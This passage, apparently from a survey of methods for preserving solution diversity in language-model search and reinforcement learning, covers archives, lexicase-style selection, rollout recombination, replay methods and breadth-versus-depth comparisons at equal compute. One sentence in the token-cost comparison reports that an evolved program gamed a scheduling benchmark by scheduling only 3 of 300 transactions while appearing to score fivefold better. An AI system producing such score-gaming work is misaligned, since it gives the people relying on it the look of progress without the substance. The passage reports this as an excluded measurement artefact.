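Zhang and colleagues also ran the system without the archive, so that it always modified its most recent working agent. This version did worse on both benchmarks, because one bad change made later improvements harder. The comparison shows that being able to return to an earlier agent helps, but it doesn't show that variety was necessary, since a system that stored only its best agent could also recover from a bad change.

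### GEPA and lexicase selection

An archive of prompts can use test cases in place of cells. In GEPA, the method that Agrawal, Tan and colleagues describe in *GEPA* (2026), a language model reads records of how a prompt performed and rewrites it. The system chooses parents from the prompts that have the best score on at least one test case, and a prompt that leads on more cases becomes a parent more often. Consider three prompts, each scored out of ten on three cases:

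| Prompt | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 9 | 2 | 20 |
| Y | 8 | 8 | 6 | 22 |
| Z | 3 | 4 | 10 | 17 |

Prompt Y has the highest total but leads on no case, so it doesn't become a parent. X is the parent two-thirds of the time and Z one-third. Selection by total score would favour Y and might lose whatever makes Z so good at the third case. A prompt that combined the strengths of X and Z would score 28.

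This closely resembles lexicase selection, a method from genetic programming, which evolves computer programs. To pick a parent, lexicase selection shuffles the test cases. It keeps only the candidates that score best on the first case, then the best of those on the second, and continues until one is left. In the table, the first case always leaves only one candidate, so X and Z become parents exactly as often as in GEPA.

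The two methods differ when candidates tie. Suppose one prompt passes cases 1, 2 and 3 and another passes cases 1 and 4. GEPA picks the first prompt 60% of the time, because both prompts count as leaders on case 1, which gives the first prompt three of the five leading places. Lexicase selection picks it 67% of the time, because when case 1 comes first, the next case breaks the tie.

Neither method needs a behaviour descriptor, but both can only detect differences that affect the scores. Two prompts that reach the same answers by different reasoning get the same scores, so neither method protects the rarer approach. Leading on a single case is also weak evidence of quality when scores are noisy.

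### Recombining pieces of different rollouts

Keeping several kinds of solution is especially useful if the search can combine them. Suppose a model gets the first half of a problem right in 1% of rollouts and the second half right in 1%, independently. In 300 rollouts, there is only a 3% chance that at least one gets both halves right, but a 90% chance that a good first half and a good second half each appear somewhere. A search could join these if it could recognise them and if the second half still made sense after a different first half.

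In May 2026, Xu, Qi and colleagues argued more generally, in *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search*, that repeated sampling and tree search rarely leave the region to which the model assigns high probability, because they build each solution by extending a single text. Joining pieces of different rollouts can produce solutions outside that region.

They measure how unlikely a text Y is by its surprisal, −log P(Y). For rollouts of T tokens, the average surprisal is the entropy H. They define a "shell" of texts whose surprisal lies within εT of H, and make two assumptions:

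- The model's uncertainty about the next token, measured as entropy, is never more than κ, whatever text came before.
- Each token carries at least ρ units of information about the next one.

If ε is larger than κ, the chance that an ordinary rollout falls outside the shell shrinks exponentially with its length. Now suppose the search cuts independent rollouts at the same m positions and joins segments from different ones. Each join breaks the connection between neighbouring tokens, so the expected surprisal rises by at least mρ. The new text has a positive chance of leaving the shell if

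mρ > εT + log 2.

For 1,000 tokens with ε = 0.5 and ρ = 1, this condition requires 501 joins, or about one every two tokens. It also requires ρ to be larger than κ, since ε is larger than κ and there are fewer than T places to join. The operators in Xu and colleagues' system typically make one or two joins at a time, too few for the guarantee to apply. Xu and colleagues present the argument as an intuition, not a formal theory. They also note that leaving the shell doesn't make a solution correct, and that random words would leave it too.

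They also measured how often recombined solutions leave the shell in practice, using rollouts from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems. They defined the shell as the middle 80% of surprisal per token, so about 10% of ordinary continuations were above it. The share rose to 33% for directly spliced solutions and 27% for solutions that the model rewrote using a piece of another. Recombination therefore roughly tripled the rate of unusual solutions, but they didn't check how many were correct.

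Xu and colleagues' full system also divides each problem into sub-goals and scores each partial solution by how many it meets. When it recombines two parents, it favours pairs that together cover more sub-goals. In one example, the question was which record label released the artist who recorded the album *Back to Bedlam*. One attempt identified James Blunt but gave Atlantic Records as the answer. Another found that both Atlantic and Custard Records were involved but also gave a wrong answer. Moving one step from the second attempt into the first led to the correct answer, Custard Records.

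They added the method to ShinkaEvolve, another system for evolving programs, and compared it with existing systems on packing 26 circles into a square. Each run used GPT-5 with a budget of $50:

| System | Mean sum of radii, three runs | Best |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | 2.418 | 2.541 |
| GEPA | 2.537 | 2.541 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 2.478 | 2.565 |
| ShinkaEvolve with recombination and sub-goals | 2.623 | 2.632 |

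AlphaEvolve reached 2.635 with much more computation. On AIME problems, the method's advantage was smaller. Given the same number of model calls, Qwen3-14B solved 49.4% with the method and 46.7% with majority voting. The 4-billion-parameter version solved 30.0% with either the method or tree search.

These results combine the effects of recombination and sub-goals. Xu and colleagues used the search to produce training solutions for logic puzzles, and separated the two effects by removing each component in turn. When the search ran without recombination, the trained model did worse than with the full method. When it ran without sub-goals, the trained model did about as well as, or worse than, one trained on ordinary rollouts, so recombination gave no benefit without sub-goals to identify which pieces were worth keeping.

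## Replaying an archive while a model is trained

A MAP-Elites archive keeps each solution until a better one of the same kind replaces it. A model in training has no such archive, and any update can make a good solution less likely. Rewarding rare solutions can't help once a solution stops appearing in the rollouts.

*Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (Li, Galhotra and Cardie, 2026) simulated how often a solution comes back after it has become rare. The toy model had two equally rewarded solution modes and groups of 8 to 32 rollouts. In 832 of 900 runs, one mode became so rare within 1,000 updates that it was expected to appear less than once per group. Only 2.6% of those modes recovered in the next 200 updates.

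Replay gives the model an archive to practise on. The trainer stores verified solutions of different kinds and adds a loss that falls when the model makes them more probable. For n stored solutions y, each answering a question x, the loss is

L_replay = −(1/n) Σ (1/|y|) log π(y | x),

where π(y | x) is the model's probability of writing y, and |y| is its length in tokens. Dividing by the length stops long solutions from dominating.

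The softmax model from earlier shows why replay helps. Ordinary training changes a correct mode's parameter at the rate p(1 − r̄), which shrinks with the mode's probability p. Replaying k stored modes with weight λ adds λ(1/k − p) to that rate, and this term does not shrink as p falls. Suppose accuracy r̄ is 90%, there are two stored modes, the rarer has a probability of 0.1%, and λ is 0.01. For the rarer mode, ordinary training contributes 0.0001 and replay contributes about 0.005, which is about fifty times as much. Replay makes this contribution even if no rollout contains the mode.

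### EliteReplay

In October 2026, Moussa and colleagues introduced EliteReplay, which builds an archive before training and replays it throughout. They tested it by training Qwen3.5-4B-Base on text-to-SQL, the task of turning a question into a database query. The training set contained 5,000 questions from BIRD, a collection based on real databases, and the archive search used 1,000 of them.

The frozen base model first writes eight queries per question. A query passes verification if it returns the same result as a reference query. MAP-Elites then makes 64 further attempts per question. A labelling model lists up to eight approaches that might work, and the search picks one that the archive lacks, favouring those it has tried least. The search gives the base model that approach and a stored query, preferably of a different kind, and asks for a new query. Each verified query goes into the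 cell for the approach it actually uses. If that cell already has a query, the archive keeps the shorter one.

The 8,000 initial queries filled 1,132 cells, and by the end of the search 72,000 queries had filled 2,708. Moussa and colleagues selected 1,500 of the stored queries, covering 780 questions, for replay. Each of the 100 training steps then used eight rollouts for each of 128 questions, plus 128 archived queries, and minimised

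L = 0.95 L_GRPO + 0.05 L_replay.

The archive stays fixed during training, and the finished model answers without consulting it.

The baselines were GRPO, SetPO, MaxRL and DPH-F. DPH-F penalises changes in behaviour on questions the base model already solves reliably. The table gives the best baseline result for each measure, with 128 attempts per question. Spider is a second text-to-SQL benchmark, whose databases do not appear in training.

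| Measure | BIRD: best baseline | BIRD: EliteReplay | Spider: best baseline | Spider: EliteReplay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@128 | 73.7% | 74.8% | 86.9% | 93.2% |
| Distinct correct strategies | 6.2 | 9.1 | 5.3 | 9.4 |
| Base-model strategies retained | 39% | 62% | 37% | 60% |

On BIRD, the lead in pass@128 is only about 17 of 1,534 questions, and the base model already reached 73.6%. The main benefit is that the trained model finds more ways to solve each question. GRPO produced only 3.0 distinct strategies, and the baselines' retention ranged from 34% to 39%. The method's single-attempt accuracy was 52.5%, which is about double the base model's 25.3% but near the bottom of the 52–56% range for the trained models.

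The retention figures probably exaggerate the loss for every method. A strategy with a 1-in-128 chance per attempt would be missing from a fresh set of 128 attempts 37% of the time, even if training had changed nothing.

Extra strategies are useful when a question is ambiguous. In AmbiQT, a benchmark of questions with two valid readings, "average earnings across all poker players" could mean averaging the individual earnings or looking up a stored average. With 128 attempts, EliteReplay covered both readings for 27.0% of questions, compared with 14.2% for the best baseline and 4.2% for GRPO. The base model covered both for 37.0%, so training still lost some readings.

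Most of the gain came from replay rather than the quality-diversity search. When ordinary correct samples from the base model replaced the archive, with the same number of generated queries, the trained model still produced 7.4 strategies on BIRD. Replay of ordinary samples therefore accounts for 4.4 of the 6.1 strategies that EliteReplay gained over GRPO, and the search for the other 1.7. Pass@128 was slightly higher with the ordinary samples, at 75.6%.

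The replay also has to continue throughout training. Fine-tuning on the archive first and then running GRPO alone gave 3.0 strategies, the same as GRPO without any archive.

### Re:Max and equal rehearsal

In the same month, d'Aliberti and colleagues published a method that fills its archive during training. Each question starts with its own empty buffer. The program stores the first correct solution that a rollout produces in each mode, up to 16 modes, and never replaces it. At each update, the program takes the next non-empty buffer in a fixed rotation and replays everything in it, giving every mode equal weight. The method is called Re:Max when combined with MaxRL, and Re:Dr when combined with Dr. GRPO.

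Equal weighting counteracts the feedback loop in which ordinary training reinforces common modes more often than rare ones. If one mode turns up nine times as often as another, replay in proportion to frequency would rehearse it nine times as often, and its loss would be lowest at the same 9 to 1 split. With equal weights, the loss for k stored modes at the level of whole modes is

−(1/k) Σ log p(m) = −log P_B + log k + KL(U ‖ q),

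where P_B is the total probability of the stored modes, q is how they divide it, and U is an even division. The loss falls when the stored modes become more probable in total or more evenly divided. Two modes with probabilities of 0.72 and 0.08 give a loss of 1.43, and an even 0.4 each gives 0.92.

### What the theorem guarantees

d'Aliberti and colleagues prove that replay prevents stored modes from vanishing in the softmax model. If the buffer stays fixed from some point on and replay keeps a constant positive weight λ, there is a positive number ε that no stored mode's probability ever falls below.

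In the proof, training moves downhill on λL_replay − F(P), where F is a bounded function that rises with accuracy P. Because this quantity can't increase and F is bounded, L_replay can't grow without limit. A stored mode's probability therefore can't reach zero, since that would make L_replay infinite.

The guaranteed minimum can be far too small to matter in practice. For two stored modes, with the replay weight and groups of 16 used in the experiments, it is around 10⁻¹⁴⁰. The same equations also imply that the idealised training approaches a state where the stored modes share all the probability equally, because both terms are at their best there. The probability of correct modes outside the buffer therefore approaches zero, as does that of wrong answers.

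The theorem assumes that each mode has its own parameter and that training takes infinitely small steps along the average update. It leaves out sampling noise, clipping and shared weights. It also applies only to questions that have a buffer, whereas the experiments test the model on questions that have none. Any gain on those questions depends on the model generalising from the stored examples.

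### Results on ModeBench

Replay raised both accuracy and variety on ModeBench, the team's benchmark of problems with several correct answers. The table shows the average change on the easiest level when replay was added. PCMD is the chance that two correct answers belong to different modes.

| Model | Dr. GRPO: pass@8 | Dr. GRPO: PCMD | MaxRL: pass@8 | MaxRL: PCMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +34 points | +0.29 | +31 points | +0.30 |
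| Falcon3-1B | +44 points | +0.27 | +13 points | +0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +28 points | +0.13 | +15 points | +0.09 |

The gains in accuracy are large partly because the model often had little to learn from in ordinary training. In the Python task, only 1.5% of the smallest model's rollout groups under Dr. GRPO contained both correct and incorrect answers, so nearly every group had zero advantages. Replay still provides an update in such cases. Even when Dr. GRPO was tuned for accuracy separately on each task, Re:Dr's PCMD was higher by 0.71 on graph colouring and 0.47 on PantryPlan (choosing ingredients), the two tasks with a reported comparison.

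Further experiments with the 0.5-billion-parameter model separate the effect of replaying successes from that of balancing them:

| Training | Mean PCMD |
|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO alone | 0.004 |
| Replay by frequency, using the RLEP method | 0.133 |
| Replay of only the first correct solution per question | 0.218 |
| Re:Dr | 0.372 |

Replaying a single success per question can't balance one mode against another, but it still gave 58% of Re:Dr's gain in PCMD. Like Moussa and colleagues' test with ordinary samples, this suggests that simply replaying earlier successes accounts for much of the gain. The RLEP method also differs from Re:Dr in how strongly it replays solutions, but a closer comparison changed only the weighting. In that comparison, equal weights gave 0.32 more modes per eight attempts than frequency weights, with no clear difference in accuracy.

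Re:Max also did better on average than methods that reward variety among current rollouts. It raised mean PCMD by 0.32 over Dr. GRPO, compared with 0.23 for GAPO and 0.07 for SetPO. However, GAPO had the largest gain on PantryPlan, and the team did not tune the competing methods for this benchmark. Re:Max also has the advantage of training on the same mode labels that determine its PCMD, while SetPO uses embeddings. Moussa and colleagues avoided this advantage by measuring strategies with a separate rule.

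On PantryPlan, where the initial model's outputs were already varied, the strongest KL penalty preserved more variety than Re:Dr (a PCMD of 0.93 compared with 0.56), with slightly higher accuracy. But the penalty limited accuracy on the algebra task MathIR, where Re:Dr reached a pass@8 of 82%, about four times as high as with the penalty.

The team also tested whether the extra modes helped when a problem changed. They withdrew one option, such as a colour or an ingredient, and checked whether any of four previously correct answers still worked. Re:Dr raised the chance that at least one did by 20 percentage points for graph colouring and 8 to 10 points in three other tasks, but by only 0.1 points in MathIR, where it had added almost no variety.

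### Which solutions to keep, and for how long

Building the archive before training allows a deliberate search for approaches that the base model rarely uses unprompted, but it takes extra computation. EliteReplay generated 72,000 queries for its archive, compared with 102,400 rollouts in training. Re:Max stores rollouts that training produces anyway, and it can include solutions that become reachable only as the model improves. However, it can store a mode only after that mode has appeared at least once, and narrowing may already have made some modes too rare to appear.

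The two methods also differ in which example of a mode they keep. EliteReplay keeps the best example in each cell, as MAP-Elites does, but it ranks queries by length, and a shorter query is not necessarily faster or easier to understand. Re:Max keeps the first solution it finds, so if that solution is clumsy, it stays for the rest of training.

Neither method drops old solutions when the model improves, but *DyJR* (2026) argues for dropping them. Its method keeps successful rollouts for only eight training steps. The loss compares each stored rollout's current probability with its probability when the model wrote it. It is lowest when the two are equal, so it mainly discourages the model from changing those probabilities.

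A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with DyJR had an average accuracy of 34.1% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 29.8% with GRPO. Accuracy was 31.7% when a fixed reference replaced the recent solutions, and 30.9% when solutions were kept for 64 steps. A language model also sorted 16 solutions to each of 50 problems, including incorrect solutions, by strategy. The base model used at least two strategies on 78% of the problems, compared with 12% for the model trained with GRPO and 58% for the one trained with DyJR.

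This is evidence that old examples can hold back accuracy, but each of the two alternatives had only one training run. The strategy count also did not include a fixed archive, so we can't tell whether recent examples preserve more strategies. One weakness of a short memory is that it stops protecting a strategy that is absent from the rollouts for more than eight steps.

### Replaying only what is fading

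Constant replay can also stop a model from improving, because the loss keeps pulling towards stored solutions that are in no danger. Li and colleagues therefore developed targeted adaptive replay (TAR). It samples 128 solutions per problem from the base model and stores up to three correct ones with very different embeddings. During training, it compares each stored solution's probability with the base model's. If b is the average fall in log-probability per token, the solution's weight is

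g = max(1 − exp(−b), 0).

A solution whose tokens are on average 10% less probable than before gets a weight of about 0.1, and one that has become more probable gets zero. Within each solution, the loss also concentrates on the tokens whose probability has fallen the most.

The table shows averages over six mathematics benchmarks for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Equation diversity is the share of equations that are not repeats, counted across eight solutions.

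| Method | pass@1 | pass@8 | Equation diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 36.7% | 59.9% | 0.48 |
| GRPO | 37.9% | 60.2% | 0.40 |
| TAR with g always 1 | 38.5% | 58.7% | 0.48 |
| TAR | 41.2% | 61.1% | 0.43 |

With g fixed at 1, the model stayed close to the base model throughout training, which explains its high variety and small gain in accuracy. That version's replay loss had a coefficient of 1, much higher than EliteReplay's 0.05, so it doesn't show that constant replay with a small coefficient has the same problem. When Moussa and colleagues raised their weight from 0.02 to 0.15, pass@1 fell only from 53.4% to 50.3%, while pass@128 stayed between 73.1% and 74.8%.

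### Forgetting and memorising

EliteReplay's reported results come from questions outside the training set, which need different answers, so reciting the archive would not help with Spider's unfamiliar databases. This matters because replay could preserve variety by making the model memorise the stored examples. Training drew 12,800 examples from a set of 1,500, so each appeared between eight and nine times on average.

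Li and colleagues tested retention more directly, counting a correct base-model solution as forgotten if its probability had fallen at least tenfold. GRPO caused severe forgetting, but with TAR the model forgot only 0–4% of solutions. This held for solutions in the replay bank, other solutions to the same problems, and solutions to problems the model had never seen. TAR therefore also protected solutions that were not stored, which the softmax model with separate parameters would not predict.

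There are signs of this across subjects too. After training only on SQL, three of the four baselines solved 25–27% of the MATH-500 mathematics problems in one attempt, down from the base model's 28.3%. EliteReplay solved 35.5%. Moussa and colleagues suggest that replay reduces forgetting by acting as rehearsal, but reduced forgetting doesn't explain why EliteReplay's accuracy rose above the base model's.

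### Limits of the evidence

An archive built from the base model can preserve only what that model could already produce. EliteReplay's directed search more than doubled the number of filled cells, but 220 of its 1,000 questions still had no replay example. Likewise, a buffer filled during training can store only what the rollouts contain. Python problems at ModeBench's easiest level average 229 known modes, but a buffer holds at most 16.

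Replay also needs a verifier, and balancing modes requires a way to tell them apart. In ordinary mathematics, checking only the final answer puts every correct derivation in the same mode, so Re:Max stores one solution per problem. d'Aliberti and colleagues found that on the AMC contest problems, replay raised Dr. GRPO's pass@32 by about 8 points to 85.0%, while MaxRL reached 85.0% with or without replay. Replaying a success can prevent a loss of accuracy without mode labels, but it adds little when the training method already protects rare successes.

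These experiments use small models, with four billion parameters for EliteReplay and mostly three billion or fewer for Re:Max. d'Aliberti and colleagues also ran a 7-billion-parameter model once on each of four ModeBench tasks. Re:Max raised average pass@8 from 45% to 79%. On MathIR, MaxRL's accuracy fell to zero and Re:Max reached 74%, but nearly all of its correct answers used the same mode. On PantryPlan, PCMD was slightly lower with replay (0.35 versus 0.38). In a separate test on eight human-written programming problems, replay raised the share of correct rollouts during training by only 1.4 percentage points.

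## Whether diversity pays at equal compute

Niching, archives and replay can all keep more kinds of solution available, but they use samples, tokens or a judge's time that could go to further attempts. Variety is worth those resources only if at least one alternative is good, the budget is large enough to reach it, and there is a way to recognise it.

### Choosing among varied answers

Suppose only approach A works on 60% of problems, and only approach B works on the other 40%. An attempt with the right approach succeeds half the time, and an attempt with the wrong one always fails. A narrow model always uses A, while a varied model picks A or B at random.

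The table shows how often each model's final answer is right under a perfect verifier and under majority voting. The assumptions for voting are that the wrong approach always leads to the same wrong answer, that all other errors differ, and that a random draw settles ties.

| Attempts | Verifier: narrow | Verifier: varied | Voting: narrow | Voting: varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 25% | 30% | 25% |
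| 3 | 53% | 58% | 38% | 23% |
| 10 | 60% | 94% | 59% | 18% |
| 100 | 60% | 100% | 60% | Under 1% |

With a verifier, the narrow model can never get past 60%. The varied model does slightly worse with one or two attempts and better from the third onwards, so the better choice depends on the budget even in this simple case.

Voting reverses the result. On a problem that needs A, half of the narrow model's attempts are right and its errors scatter, so the right answer wins. The varied model is right in only a quarter of its attempts and gives the same wrong answer in half of them, so the wrong answer wins. The reversal depends on that shared wrong answer. If the wrong approach led to scattered answers instead, ten votes from the varied model would be right 77% of the time, compared with 59% for the narrow one.

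Real verifiers fall between these extremes, and a slightly faulty one is least reliable when correct answers are rare. For example, a verifier might accept every correct answer and 2% of wrong ones. If a quarter of attempts are correct, 94% of the answers it accepts are correct, but if only one attempt in a hundred is correct, that share falls to 34%, and further sampling doesn't raise it.

*Revisiting Test-Time Scaling* (Chung, Hsiao and colleagues, 2025) measures how voting on mathematics problems improves with more samples. As the number of votes increased from 2 to 256, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 39.2% to 65.8%. A version of the model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning rose from 65.2% to 80.8%. Chung and colleagues attribute the first model's larger gain to its greater variety, but it also had more room to improve. They then trained the second model on the opening 512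 tokens of solutions, 90% of which came from the first model. After this training, it reached 80% with an eighth as many samples as before. This supports their explanation, although the new openings could have been better as well as more varied.

A noisy score can also lead a search to pick the wrong candidate. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ways to search for scaffolds, programs that arrange several calls to a language model. Each search chose its best scaffold by testing candidates on a small set of competition problems. On new problems, every chosen scaffold's accuracy dropped by more than 10%, and all of them did worse than a simple majority vote. When the researchers gave the most promising candidates a second, longer test, random sampling found a scaffold about as good as a ten-vote majority.

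### Breadth against depth

A search can spend its budget on breadth, meaning new attempts from scratch, or on depth, meaning improvements to attempts it already has. Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Know Thy Reasoner*, derive when depth wins. A search has N attempts and uses a fraction α of them to look for the best approach, then spends the rest on that approach alone. Let θ be the success rate of the best approach, θ̄ the model's average success rate, and π the share of attempts that use the best approach. Depth does at least as well as ordinary sampling if

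α ≤ 1 − log(1 − θ̄) / log(1 − θ).

To find the best approach with probability 1 − η, the search needs

α ≥ log(1/η) / [N log(1/(1 − π))].

With 16 attempts, θ = 0.3, θ̄ = 0.1 and π = 0.2, the first condition allows up to 11 exploratory attempts, which is also the number needed for a 90% chance of finding the best approach. The chance that at least one of the remaining five attempts succeeds is then 83%, compared with 81% for 16 ordinary attempts. The 83% figure ignores successes during exploration and the 9% chance of missing the best approach. If only a tenth of attempts used the best approach, finding it would take 22 attempts, more than the whole budget. The formula also favors depth by assuming that the search can tell which approach is best.

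Choraria and colleagues tested eight models on 1,024 hard mathematics problems. Their two depth methods kept six varied openings and spent the remaining budget reworking failed attempts. One method restarted a failed attempt from points where the model was uncertain about the next token, and the other had the model criticise the attempt and try again. The table shows pass@16.

| Model | Ordinary sampling | Branching | Self-critique |
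|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 90.0% | 63.8% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, instruct | 91.2% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, RLVR | 68.9% | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| OLMo-3 7B, base | 85.1% | 90.7% | 88.3% |
| OLMo-3 7B, instruct | 68.0% | 81.5% | 80.9% |
| OLMo-3 7B, RLVR | 72.0% | 83.0% | 78.1% |
| Nemotron-3 30B, base | 92.8% | 77.3% | 83.2% |
| Nemotron-3 30B, instruct | 49.9% | 64.4% | 69.4% |

They conclude that the right strategy depends on how varied a model's attempts are. Base models try many approaches and need breadth, while models with further training try fewer and benefit from depth. Seven of the eight models fit this account. The exception is the OLMo base model, which gained from both depth methods. The largest gain, for the Nemotron instruct model, is hard to interpret because that model often ran out of tokens.

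The team also measured variety directly from the text of the solutions. Base models produced the most varied solutions in every family, but their wrong solutions differed more from one another than their correct ones did, so much of that variety did not provide alternative correct solutions.

Depth doesn't have to mean staying with one approach. Choraria and colleagues also analyse a model that gets two tries and switches approach with probability ρ if the first fails. Switching changes its chance of success by

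ρ Σᵢ πᵢ(1 − θᵢ)(θ̄₋ᵢ − θᵢ),

where θ̄₋ᵢ is the average success rate of the other approaches. Suppose a model uses approach A 80% of the time, with a success rate of 10%, and approach B otherwise, with a success rate of 50%. Always switching after a failure raises its chance of success from 30% to 55%. If the success rates were the other way round, switching would lower it by about 9 percentage points. Switching helps when a failure suggests that the model has chosen a poor approach, but the team did not test this part of the theory.

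### Novelty or local refinement

In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied which behaviors make a language model useful in evolutionary search. They ran the same search with 15 models on eight tasks, including route planning and prompt writing, and collected 72,000 candidates. They measured a candidate's novelty by its distance from the nearest earlier one.

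Average novelty did not predict the final score. The best predictor was how often a model improved on the best solution so far, which explained about twice as much of the variation as the model's ability to solve the task without a search. This is partly true by construction, since a search that improves its best solution more often will usually end with a better one. The rate at which candidates beat their own parents is more informative. Once the analysis included this rate, the size of the change from parent to child no longer mattered. Novelty made improvements more likely when the candidates in a generation were close together.

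Zhang and colleagues also replaced some of the candidates with ones from a model that was about as capable but worse at refining. Scores fell sharply on route planning and bin packing. Mixing models can therefore add variety, as in the *DEI* experiment, but it can also reduce quality.

The study doesn't show that novelty is useless in general, because its search gave unusual solutions with low scores little chance of leading to better ones. It chose parents from the fittest 20% of the population and discarded the least fit candidates. The models were also old by late 2026; GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro were among the strongest.

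### How to divide a fixed number of calls

*Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (Xing, He and colleagues, 2026) varied depth and breadth directly. Its greedy search makes N changed copies of the best program in each of T generations, so it uses N × T calls. With T = 1 it is best-of-N, and with N = 1 it repeatedly refines a single program.

Xing and colleagues used three geometry tasks: packing circles, placing points so that their largest and smallest distances are as similar as possible, and the Heilbronn problem of placing points so that the smallest triangle between them is as large as possible. A score of 1 matches the best published result. With 128 calls to Qwen3-8B, the best split between breadth and depth beat best-of-N by 0.12 on circle packing and 0.10 on the distance task. These gains are somewhat overstated because the best split was picked after the results were known.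 Greater depth worked better on circle packing, though many splits did about equally well, while the distance task needed a balance of breadth and depth. Xing and colleagues suggest that breadth matters more when the model rarely proposes the right kind of algorithm, because refinement can't help until one attempt has found it.

They then compared greedy search with island systems, giving each 512 calls. They also tried ten separate greedy runs that shared the 512 calls, with the next call going either to a random run or to one chosen by a bandit rule, as in AdaEvolve. These are the mean scores for Qwen3-8B:

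| Search | Circle packing | Distances | Heilbronn |
|---|---|---|---|
| One greedy run | 0.999 | 0.960 | 0.678 |
| OpenEvolve | 0.828 | 0.956 | 0.606 |
| CodeEvolve | 0.769 | 0.841 | 0.517 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 0.999 | 0.910 | 0.738 |
| Ten runs, random choice | 0.996 | 0.970 | 0.715 |
| Ten runs, bandit choice | 1.000 | 0.960 | 0.874 |

Separate runs helped most on the Heilbronn problem, where a single run often got stuck. The bandit's score there has a standard error of 0.17, so its lead is uncertain. With the larger Qwen3-14B, all three island systems beat greedy search on the distance task. ShinkaEvolve's good result on circle packing may be partly due to its prompt, which recommends a suitable optimisation library.

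### Program search at equal cost

Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve with two simple methods on nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per problem for each method. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. In the other method, the model writes a batch of programs, then is given a random selection of those that ran and writes more. This matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six problems, although the selection doesn't favour programs with higher scores. The researchers could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so the individual wins are weak evidence, but the comparison gives no sign that the more complex system is better.

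Many comparisons give each method the same number of proposed programs, even though some methods use far more tokens per program. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, analysed 600 runs of OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve on five tasks. Each proposal used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, because the prompt contains the current program and part of the archive, while an independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000. A comparison with equal numbers of programs therefore lets evolution use about six times as many tokens as independent sampling.

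With equal tokens, evolution's lead over sampling was at most 5% in 12 of the 15 combinations of system and task, and sampling was slightly ahead in one of those 12. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, evolution still led by 23–28%. These figures exclude programs that cheated. Before they were excluded, one system appeared to beat sampling fivefold on a scheduling task with a program that scheduled only 3 of 300 transactions. Oved and colleagues call their margins lower bounds because evolution was still improving at the end of the comparison, while sampling had nearly stopped improving.

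Independent sampling takes little compute but never uses feedback. In *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (November 2026), Xu, Han and colleagues extended the comparison to methods that refine programs without an archive. They ran each method with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 40 programming contest problems, with 600,000 tokens per problem. The table shows mean contest scores when the methods could test their programs on five public cases.

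| Search | Programs tested per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Separate six-step refinements from scratch | 54 | 1,560 |
| FlashEvolve, which usually restarts from the best program | 41 | 1,542 |
| One continuous refinement | 36 | 1,458 |
| AIDE, a tree search that expands the best program | 47 | 1,429 |
| Best-of-N | 96 | 1,426 |
| ShinkaEvolve, the team's own version | 27 | 1,402 |

Best-of-N tested the most programs but revised none. ShinkaEvolve tested the fewest and gained less from each one. Even with twice the tokens, ShinkaEvolve remained 108 points behind FlashEvolve. OpenEvolve, which ran in a different batch, finished about 200 points behind both FlashEvolve and the separate refinements.

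The highest-scoring method keeps some variety with little overhead, since its separate refinements resemble the lineages of deterministic crowding. The evidence that restarting beats one long refinement is weaker. With 50 public cases instead of five, the four refinement methods scored too similarly to rank.

### A long attempt or an evolving population

Formal mathematics offers a similar comparison, with a proof checker as an almost perfect verifier. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, introduced AlphaProof Nexus, which solved 9 of 353 problems posed by Paul Erdős. According to *OEIS Open* (2026), the system keeps a shared population of proof sketches with some steps missing, and language models revise sketches drawn from it until one is complete.

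In October 2026, *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues) compared this system with a simple loop in which one model edits a proof, reads the checker's errors and periodically summarises its progress. Both used Gemini 3.1 Pro. On five Erdős problems, a single long attempt with the loop succeeded 82.5% of the time at a mean cost of $121 per success, compared with 76% and $317 for the evolutionary system.

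The long attempt also beat repetition at moderate budgets. With the cost of failures included, one attempt reached 82.5% for $138, while a group of three needed $202 to do at least as well. Repetition reached higher success rates at larger budgets. A long attempt can still contain variety, because the model can abandon one approach and try another.

Erdős problem 125 is not among the five problems because the simple loop never solved it. All sixteen of the loop's attempts ended when the proof checker ran out of time, whereas the evolutionary system found a proof.

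Evolution also did better in *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), where the task was to write control programs for mobile networks. With 64 proposals per run, three versions of evolution kept improving, while prompting alone gained little after the first few proposals. The experiment matched the number of proposals, not tokens, so evolution may have used more tokens. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) fixed the number of generated programs and found that OpenEvolve-style search was competitive but not always the best.

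### Informed changes, costly attempts and shared biases

These results differ from those in evolutionary computation partly because a language model doesn't make blind changes. In the parcel example, once the population had lost parcel C, only a chance mutation could bring it back. A language model that reads the list of parcels can add parcel C to any load. It therefore depends less on the population to preserve parts of solutions, so refining one good candidate can achieve more than it would with random mutation.

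Lehman and Stanley's maze experiments allowed 250,000 evaluations per run, while Xu and colleagues' version of ShinkaEvolve tested 27 programs, too few to fill most archives. Keeping an old solution in a classical algorithm takes little more than memory, but a language-model search uses tokens every time a stored program appears in a prompt. Examples from the archive filled almost half of each ShinkaEvolve prompt. Replay avoids using these extra tokens when the model answers.

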